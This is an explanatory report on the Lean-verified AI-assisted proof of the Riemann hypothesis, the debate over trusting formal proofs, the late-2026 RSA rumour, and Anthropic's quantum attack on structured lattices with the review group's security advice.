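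DeMillo and Lipton's example of a bad definition comes from Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples to work out which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton conclude that this process never finishes for truly interesting theorems, so "Formal provers will always report *FAILED*".

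Lean's acceptance of the Riemann proof two days later is a clear counterexample. Mathematicians had settled the definition of the zeta function long before Lean existed, and Mathlib's reviewers had already turned it into code. The objection is much stronger for the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on thousands of lines of code that people may not have read carefully.

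DeMillo and Lipton cite the Collatz episode and blame "shared architectural blind spots" for nanoda's failure, but according to de Moura, the two programs had unrelated bugs. DeMillo and Lipton are right that checkers don't remove the need for trust, since a mathematician who accepts the Riemann proof has to trust programs, compilers and computers. But referees make mistakes too, and a software check has the advantage that it can be rerun on different hardware.

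DeMillo returned to the subject on 23 November in Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), where he contrasted Conrad's months of reading with "rubber-stamping an exit code" and mentioned critics who had found "vacuous intermediate definitions" in Alpöge's archive. A vacuous definition describes nothing, so a lemma about it may prove much less than its name suggests. This could badly mislead someone trying to learn the argument from the code, but it can't make the final theorem false, because the kernels checked every step from those lemmas to a statement that uses only Mathlib's definitions.

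*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) agrees with the 1979 paper that accepting a proof is a social process, but argues that the earlier paper was wrong about where that process would end up. It recounts Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which combined 250 pages with three gigabytes of computation. Referees could not certify the proof, but a proof assistant eventually did. Hales (2026) estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that writing the formal proof took about 20 years of human work.

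The events of 20 and 21 November fit this description. People had written and reviewed Mathlib's definition, argued about standards for claimed proofs, and built checkers in response to each other's bug reports. They then lent computers, compared results and published their logs. All of this was human scrutiny of the statement and the software instead of the 17 million lines, and it was the better use of their time for finding out whether the theorem is true.

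Some mathematicians accept such a result without being satisfied by it. A week before Alpöge's announcement, Benjamin Friedman wrote in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He would not say he knows a result is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself, and by that standard nobody yet knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true.

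### A proof that nobody can yet explain

Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. The proof had passed Buzzard's four questions, but Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett (2026) quotes this remark in *After the heroes*, alongside Tao's suggestion that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing results.

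The outline of the proof is already fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into a hard estimate and two more familiar steps. The estimate is that certain weighted sums over primes never rise above roughly x^(1/2) across certain long ranges of x. The next step shows that this limit rules out any zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2. The last step rules out nontrivial zeros with real part less than 1/2, because a symmetry of the zeta function pairs each of them with a zero whose real part is greater than 1/2.

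Most of the difficulty lies in the estimate. It uses a chain of about √x theta lifts, which carry information from one family of highly symmetric functions to another. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of using such a long chain. The chain imitates Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used for an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in a different number system, where one can count how many times a polynomial vanishes at a point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing, so the chain serves as a substitute.

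This division of credit relies on Alpöge's own account, because he published a timeline of the work, from 6 October to 16 November, but not the full exchanges. He describes guiding Claude towards the right setting and then falling behind as it completed the argument. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's comparison of this long, expert-guided effort with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore weaker evidence than OpenAI's results of what an AI system can do alone, although its mathematics is far more important.

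People began writing readable accounts almost immediately. Rubinstein, working with Claude, Codex and Gemini, posted 164 pages on 21 November and 265 pages the next day. His draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from the hard estimate, then reduces that estimate to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that also leaves a crucial arithmetic bound unproved. Both drafts explain why the estimate would imply the Riemann hypothesis, but a reader who wants a proof of the estimate still has to read the Lean code, which Sernau's shorter version makes more realistic.

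The philosophers of mathematics De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be shareable and intelligible and give people insight. By their definition, Alpöge's archive is not yet a proof. Their definition is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from a proof, but a poor way to report the result, because a reader told there is "no proof" will probably conclude that the hypothesis is still open. It is clearer to say that the theorem is correct and that people don't yet understand the argument.

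The theorem is also useful before anyone understands its proof. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those results no longer need the condition, although DeMillo and Lipton write that nobody systematically goes through the literature removing the words "if the conjecture is true". The generalised version also removes the condition from a fast 1970s test for prime numbers. Key Material sums up what the proof means for cryptography as "nothing at all", and none of this provides a way to factor RSA keys.

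The Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize has a waiting period of two years after publication, according to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on 25 November that the proof still lacked both a definitive exposition and the institute's recognition. Alpöge plans a proper write-up and talks, and expects other people to simplify the argument a great deal. The two years are unlikely to begin until he or someone else publishes a full written proof.

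## The RSA rumour and Anthropic's lattice papers

On 16 November 2026, four days before Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers results about lattice problems. It published them in four papers on 30 November. In the two weeks between, a rumour spread on social media and then in the press that an AI company had broken RSA. The papers have nothing to do with RSA. The main one describes a quantum attack on some lattice problems. At the key sizes used in practice, this attack would be far slower than attacks cryptographers already knew.

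### Google's results on RSA

AI systems had produced some real results on RSA that month, which may have made the story easier to believe. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 9 November that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had found one way to lower the cost of forging a signature for a 1,024-bit key and another to lower the cost of factoring the key. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

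Factoring does more damage than forgery, because it gives an attacker the key rather than one false signature. Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language report *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, puts the number of requests needed for one forgery at four billion and the saving in computing at a factor of 3.5. A system answering 1,000 requests a second would need 46 days to answer that many. A 3.5-fold cut in the work of factoring would lower the earlier estimate for a 1,024-bit key from about 900 GPU-years to about 260. The estimate for a 2,048-bit key would fall from a trillion GPU-years to nearly 300 billion, which is still far too much for a practical attack.

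Google Research had also released six AI-generated mathematics papers, which BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) names as a likely source of the rumour. Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, explained that the papers prove the running time of the number field sieve, the method behind the factoring records, without relying on unproved assumptions. The proof makes predictions about key lengths better supported, but it doesn't make the sieve any faster. After a few retellings, "AI has proved how fast we can factor" could easily become "AI has found a fast way to factor", though nobody has shown that this happened.

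### From the first post to publication

On 16 November nothing was public, so an outsider had no reason to change their mind about any AI system. That changed on 25 November, when Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he was "virtually certain", from several reliable sources, that the AI labs were sitting on "one or more bombshells" in cryptography. He was much less confident about what they were, and worried that the details had changed as people passed them on. He also predicted that some of the algorithms AI finds will break cryptographic systems now in use.

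This was hearsay, but it came from a well-connected theorist who said which parts of it he trusted. OpenAI and Anthropic had also just published a series of major proofs, so another one was plausible. A reader could reasonably conclude that the labs had probably found something in cryptography, but could not tell from the post which system was affected.

BigGo Finance reported the next day that Aaronson had said OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a way to factor large numbers in polynomial time on ordinary computers. Aaronson's post doesn't mention factoring, although he was also answering readers' questions on his blog. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks much of the early talk came from people misreading Aaronson.

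On 27 November Aaronson clarified what he knew in *Every call* (Aaronson, 2026), a comic telephone conversation with an invented financial newsletter writer who wants to know which cryptocurrencies to sell. Between the jokes, Aaronson said he had specific information about one result, a major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis that the labs would soon release and that would pose no imminent danger to any system in use. He had separately heard endless rumours of worse, which he took seriously, but he had no specific information about them.

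The post was the best public evidence available before publication, and it proved accurate. It let an evaluator separate a theoretical result, which a named person with some knowledge of it had vouched for, from the claim about RSA, which had no identifiable source. A security officer who read the post had no reason to replace anything that weekend. People looking for a statement may have missed the message because of the post's format.

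America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a tracking page still in draft, rated the RSA claim "low" on 28 November. Its scale is a sensible one:

- **Low** means there is only a rumour, with no method, demonstration or proof.
- **Mixed** means a lab has published a method or statement that nobody independent has checked.
- **Credible** means outside cryptographers have checked the method, or anyone can repeat a demonstration on a non-trivial key.
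- **Confirmed** means someone has broken RSA keys of real size in a way others can repeat.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, reached a similar view that day. It had seen no specific information pointing to an immediate practical threat and no public confirmation of the fast-factoring rumour.

Over the same weekend, Elon Musk said he was hearing from "a few people" that a lab might have cracked RSA-2048. Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer who had factored RSA-896 in September, posted a link to a new organisation, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose website listed 21 cryptographers and a "forthcoming" statement. Weis then explained that CIRG was independent of Anthropic and that he hadn't meant to hint at anything (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). The link didn't support the claim about RSA, but it was still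 informative, because so many well-known people would hardly have prepared a statement about nothing, and an expert could have noticed how many of them work on lattices.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security said on 30 November that its experts were "intensively reviewing" claims that RSA-2048 had been broken, according to a Reuters report cited in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026). The article's headline says that the agency "warns RSA may have been cracked", which goes further than the agency's statement. A national computer security agency has to look into a claim like this even if it thinks the claim is probably false.

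Neither Musk, the head of SpaceX, nor the government agency added any evidence for the rumour, though by then both seemed to support it, as did a prominent scientist. Musk had heard it from other people, and the agency was examining a claim that was already circulating. Nobody had published the factors of a new number from the RSA list, which would have proved the claim within minutes.

The title of Anthropic's main paper leaked that morning. Charles Hoskinson, a blockchain entrepreneur whom Anthropic had briefed, had posted a hash of the title on Sunday so that he could later prove he had known it. A hash hides a text only if nobody can guess the text. Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to generate plausible titles until one had the same hash. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it and keeping the string secret.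 The same precaution is needed when a hash is used to show that a proof existed by a certain date.

The title named a class of lattices and a quantum algorithm, so an expert could now rule out RSA as the paper's subject. According to Martin, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi also posted that he had seen a "very significant" result and that it didn't concern RSA. At about six that evening, Anthropic published the four papers and CIRG published its assessment. On America 2.0's scale, the lattice attack would have gone straight to "mixed", while the RSA claim's rating stayed the same.

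### Structured and unstructured lattices

The main paper is about structured lattices. Their difference from unstructured lattices is easiest to see in the equations of learning with errors (LWE). In plain LWE, each equation has its own random coefficient for every unknown, so 512 equations in 512 unknowns have 262,144 coefficients, and a computer has to generate and multiply them all.

A structured version produces most of the coefficients by a rule. With four equations in four unknowns, for example, four numbers determine all sixteen coefficients. Suppose the first equation has the coefficients 3, 5, 2 and 7. The second has the same numbers moved one place to the right, and the 7 that falls off the end returns at the front with its sign changed, giving −7, 3, 5, 2. Repeating the rule gives −2, −7, 3, 5 for the third equation and −5, −2, −7, 3 for the fourth.

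When the number of places, n, is a power of 2, mathematicians call the number system behind this rule a power-of-two cyclotomic ring, and n is its degree. Cryptographers can also arrange several such blocks in a square, with k blocks on each side, to form a module lattice of rank k. The three sizes of ML-KEM all use blocks of degree 256 and differ in rank.

| Size of ML-KEM | Rank k | Unknowns | Random coefficients | The same number of unknowns without structure |
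|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 2 | 512 | 1,024 | 262,144 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 3 | 768 | 2,304 | 589,824 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 4 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 1,048,576 |

The structure makes keys shorter and computation faster, but it gives an attacker a pattern to look for. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, writes that the most practical attacks essentially ignore the pattern and treat a structured lattice as if it were as hard as an unstructured one. Aaronson had been uneasy about the structure for years. When NIST chose its lattice standards in 2022, he asked people why they didn't accept longer keys in exchange for a less structured problem, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. Part of the answer is surely that people adopt efficient systems, and one with much longer keys might have spread more slowly than ML-KEM did.

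### What the main paper proves

Anthropic's theorem is that a quantum computer can solve certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of LWE, in quasipolynomial time. According to CIRG's summary, the number of steps for a fixed rank is n raised to a power that grows like log n, and this power is larger for higher ranks. Cryptographers had believed that the number of steps had to grow much faster. An unreleased version of Claude found the result, which holds only because of the lattices' structure.

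CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NIST requires that breaking its standards take at least about 2^143 ordinary operations. CIRG calls the attack "galactic", a term for algorithms that outperform others only on problems too large to arise in practice.

Suppose the new attack took exactly 2^1000 operations at n = 256 with a rank of 2, and grew as n^(C log2 n), which makes C about 15.6. Suppose also that the best older attack takes 2^143 operations there and that its exponent grows in proportion to n. The new attack would then overtake the old one at roughly n = 4,000, where both would need more than 2^2200 operations. Since CIRG's figure is a lower bound, the real crossing point is probably at a larger n.

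The theorem also applies less directly to the standards than a headline would suggest. The advantage appears as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA become stronger by raising the rank and keep n at 256. The theorem may matter more for FN-DSA, a third lattice system on NIST's list, which becomes stronger by raising n from 512 to 1,024. Ryan includes it among the systems whose strength needs reassessing. On the curve used above, that increase in n raises the exponent of the computation the new attack needs by less than a quarter, while the exponent for the older attack doubles. Both attacks would still be far from feasible at those sizes. CIRG's published figure covers only ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so a separate one for FN-DSA would be useful.

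To threaten ML-KEM-512, somebody would have to shrink the attack's exponent to about a seventh of its current size, which is much harder than improving an ordinary running time. Estimates of the qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell by a factor of about 2^10 in fifteen years, whereas this attack would need an improvement of at least 2^857. But the constants in a new algorithm are often wasteful, and a better idea can remove a large part of an exponent at once. CIRG expects improvements soon but leaves open whether they will ever reduce the computation needed at the sizes in use.

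Aaronson wrote, before he could read the paper, that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography are "not really 'post-quantum' at all". That is fair if it means that the underlying problems no longer look hard for quantum computers as n grows, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to use ML-KEM. Anthropic's announcement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, calls the result a "limited signal" that people could find weaknesses in structured lattices in the future. This is more accurate, though a company has an interest in sounding calm about a result it has just released.

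In the same announcement, Anthropic says it tested whether the attack could become a practical threat to widely used systems and that "it could not". That is too strong, because the tests can only show that Anthropic's people and models failed to turn the attack into such a threat.

CIRG also mentions, in a footnote, separate attacks that run on ordinary computers. They use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving a standard kind of logic puzzle with n unknowns takes time exponential in n. The attacks on structured lattices are "slightly subexponential", meaning that the exponent of their running time grows slightly more slowly than the problem size. CIRG gives no concrete running times for them. Anthropic reported finding no better attacks for ordinary computers, but the footnote shows that others have found attacks that are better at least asymptotically.

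### The support for unstructured lattices

The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, according to both Anthropic and CIRG. They can't prove that any lattice system is secure, because such a proof would also settle P versus NP. Like Regev's proof, these results can only tie a system's security more tightly to long-studied problems.

Anthropic also told the cryptographers that it had found no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured systems, or in ordinary attacks on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG counts this, together with the three papers, as "meaningful evidence" for unstructured lattices. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard Anthropic tried. A failed search by thousands of agents over several weeks would deserve much more weight than a few failed prompts. CIRG seems to recognise this, because it asks AI labs to publish what they tried,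 which systems resisted and how much effort went into each.

Anyone who wants to act on this evidence can already use FrodoKEM, the plain-LWE system that Simon's claim would have broken. Anthropic's attack doesn't apply to it.

### From the papers to the Lean files

Chen's and Simon's lattice papers each contained a false step that experts took days to find. Anthropic released Lean versions of its proofs, and Lean's kernel has already ruled out false steps in them, so the theorems in the Lean files are proved. That makes this result much more secure on its first day than either of those papers was after a week.

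Whether the formal statements match the theorems in the papers is a separate question, the first of four that Buzzard posed on Xena. Martin reports that, according to Anthropic, only AI models had compared the two. No human mathematician had independently checked the proofs by 1 December, and nobody seems to have published such a check in the following days.

The comparison is harder here than it was for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement is short and uses only Mathlib's definitions. A theorem about a quantum algorithm needs definitions of a quantum circuit, its size, the lattices it accepts and what counts as success. For example, a formal statement could say that for every lattice there is a small circuit that outputs its shortest vector. This is true but worthless, because for any one lattice there is a circuit that just prints the answer. The real claim is that a single procedure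 works for every lattice. The two formal statements differ only in the order of a few symbols, and the kernel would accept a correct proof of either. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic's files contain this mistake, but a reader would have to check for it.

Anthropic's repository includes a document on "departures", the places where the formal version differs from the papers. DeMillo links to it in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) to support his point that formal correctness does not establish every claim in the papers. Publishing such a document is good practice because it gives reviewers a place to start. They need to judge each departure separately. The formal version may be more general than the paper's, which is harmless, or it may cover only a special case. It may also assume an earlier theorem instead of proving it, in which case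 the result is only as reliable as that theorem. If AI models drew up the list, it will omit any departures they overlooked.

AI models are probably better at comparing two statements than at judging a long proof, but the record so far doesn't justify leaving that comparison to them. In DeepMind's run on the Erdős problems a year earlier, two-thirds of the answers that an AI checker accepted were wrong. The website of Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of mathematics that AI has translated into Lean, has a notice that humans must verify that the formal statements match the originals.

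DeMillo and Aaronson disagree about how much such gaps matter. Aaronson had complained on 25 November about people who seize on a minor discrepancy between a Lean proof and the written one to pretend that a problem is still open. He assumes that a proof released by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there is information to the contrary. Given how these proofs have fared, that is sensible for a mathematician deciding what to believe. But a security officer needs to know how many operations the attack takes at n = 256, which can't be worked out from a formal theorem that gives only the rate of growth. If the formal theorem had a worse constant in the exponent than the paper, the algorithm would still be quasipolynomial and Aaronson could rightly call the difference trivial, but the number of operations depends on that constant.

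So two people with different skills need to complete the verification. One needs to compare the formal statements with the papers, and the other needs to check the estimate of the computing resources required, which no Lean file covers.

### The review group and its advice

CIRG's 21 members are well qualified for both tasks. They include Peikert, Daniele Micciancio and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, who all work on lattices, and Heninger, who worked on the RSA-250 record. Green, who assessed the HAWK and AES attacks in July, is also a member, as is Aggarwal, who urged people to check Chen's proof before discussing its consequences. The members serve in a personal capacity.

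Some of them have a professional stake in the answer. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and he and Peikert were among the inventors of the ring version of LWE. This is hard to avoid, since the people who best understand structured lattices are mostly those who built systems on them. It would be more worrying if the group had dismissed the attack, but it called for more alternatives to the standards its own members had designed.

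The group's independence is also limited in other ways. Anthropic chose which cryptographers saw the results early, and CIRG says only that they were "several of us". Otto noted on 29 November that the website did not explain how the group picks incidents, how it will publish its findings or whether it has any formal authority. CIRG also calls its statement an initial assessment and refers to the main result as Anthropic's claim, so it would be wrong to cite the 21 names as 21 checks of the proof.

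CIRG discloses that its members used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate the number of operations it needs. They were right to optimise first, because an estimate for an unoptimised version would have been a poor measure of the danger. They used assumptions that favour the attacker, but the statement doesn't include the calculation, so outsiders can't repeat it. For most attacks this would be a serious gap, but this estimate is so high that almost no arithmetic error could make the attack practical. Even if it were too high by a factor of a trillion trillion, or about 2^80, the attack would still need more than 2^920 operations.

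The group's advice is mostly to carry on:

- Organisations should continue replacing RSA and similar systems, which a far smaller quantum computer could break.
- Those adopting the NIST standards should choose the highest security level that each application can support.
- They should combine systems that rest on different mathematical foundations, and build software in which they can swap one system for another quickly.
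- NIST and other bodies should standardise a wider range of designs, even less efficient ones.

The second point is especially useful against this attack, because a higher level of ML-KEM means a higher rank, and the exponent in the amount of computation the attack needs grows with the rank. The third point, pairing ML-KEM with another system, helps against this attack only if the other system also withstands quantum computers. Most people who use ML-KEM already pair it with an older system, and Aaronson lists this among his reasons for not worrying. That pairing protects against an ordinary computer that breaks ML-KEM, but not against Anthropic's attack. The attack, like Simon's algorithm, needs a quantum computer, which could also break the older system by running Shor's algorithm.

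Ryan, who writes for the security company Trail of Bits, tells people who already use these systems to do nothing for now, because they are more likely to expose data by making a mistake while rushing to change keys. NIST had made no statement by 1 December, and he expects that resolving the question will take weeks or months. This fits CIRG's advice, which concerns the next system an organisation installs rather than the one it is running.

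### Two weeks of private review

The early access clearly improved what the public got on 30 November. When Chen's paper appeared without warning in 2024, people spent the first days arguing about which systems it affected. This time a cost estimate and a list of recommendations came out on the same evening as the papers. Without them, many readers would have seen "quantum algorithm" and "ML-KEM" together and assumed that ML-KEM was broken. The delay would also have been essential if outsiders had made the attack practical, which Anthropic couldn't rule out at the start.

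The drawback was that for a fortnight many people knew something was coming, but few could say what. Anthropic had briefed the US government and people outside CIRG, including Hoskinson. Some of this information leaked and started a panic, but too little was known to end it. In *Cryptopocalypse*, Recht (2026) blames the people who spread the talk and calls it irresponsible. He adds that no useful quantum computer exists, so the prospect of one destroying encryption doesn't frighten him. That is a fair answer to the lattice result, but not to the RSA rumour, which was supposed to concern ordinary computers.

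Aaronson says that he merely refused to lie when readers asked him, and that he doesn't understand why Anthropic didn't release the paper once the rumours had started, given that the threat wasn't imminent. His case is stronger. Nobody needed the delay to write a fix, as they might have with a software flaw. The review was useful, but Anthropic could have kept it and still ended most of the speculation by publishing a short notice on 26 or 27 November. Anthropic needed to say only that it had a theoretical result about lattices, that the result did not concern RSA or threaten keys in use, and that the papers would follow on Monday.

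### The findings that remain unpublished

Two days after the papers came out, the National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of US national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports that AI companies had warned the government privately, and that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. Mowshowitz, citing press reports, attributes the warning to unpublished findings at both OpenAI and Anthropic; it didn't come from the four papers. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings*, reports that the advisory named neither the companies nor the affected systems.

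So the people who suspected that the labs were holding something back were right, and Aaronson had been careful not to rule this out. The claim that RSA-2048 was broken is no better supported than before. Outsiders have an announcement from an agency that has seen more than they have, but it includes nothing they could check. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that government agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat" from the recent advances. That wording doesn't rule out a narrow threat or a more distant one.

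On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used system based on elliptic curves. Companies don't lightly replace something built into every browser, so Google and Mozilla may well know of a weakness. But the announcement isn't evidence of what any weakness is or how hard it would be to exploit.

For most organisations, the advice is the same whichever system is affected. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the real measure of readiness is now how quickly an organisation can change its encryption, not its faith in any single algorithm. Organisations already needed to replace RSA and elliptic curves because of quantum computers, and they can do so sooner without knowing the secret.

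Checking what the labs have found will get harder. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, Axios reported on 6 December that the US administration had asked the labs to pause this work, partly because it feared China might steal the work, and Reuters confirmed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused. A week earlier, CIRG had asked the same companies to tell cryptographers which systems they had attacked and which had withstood the attacks.
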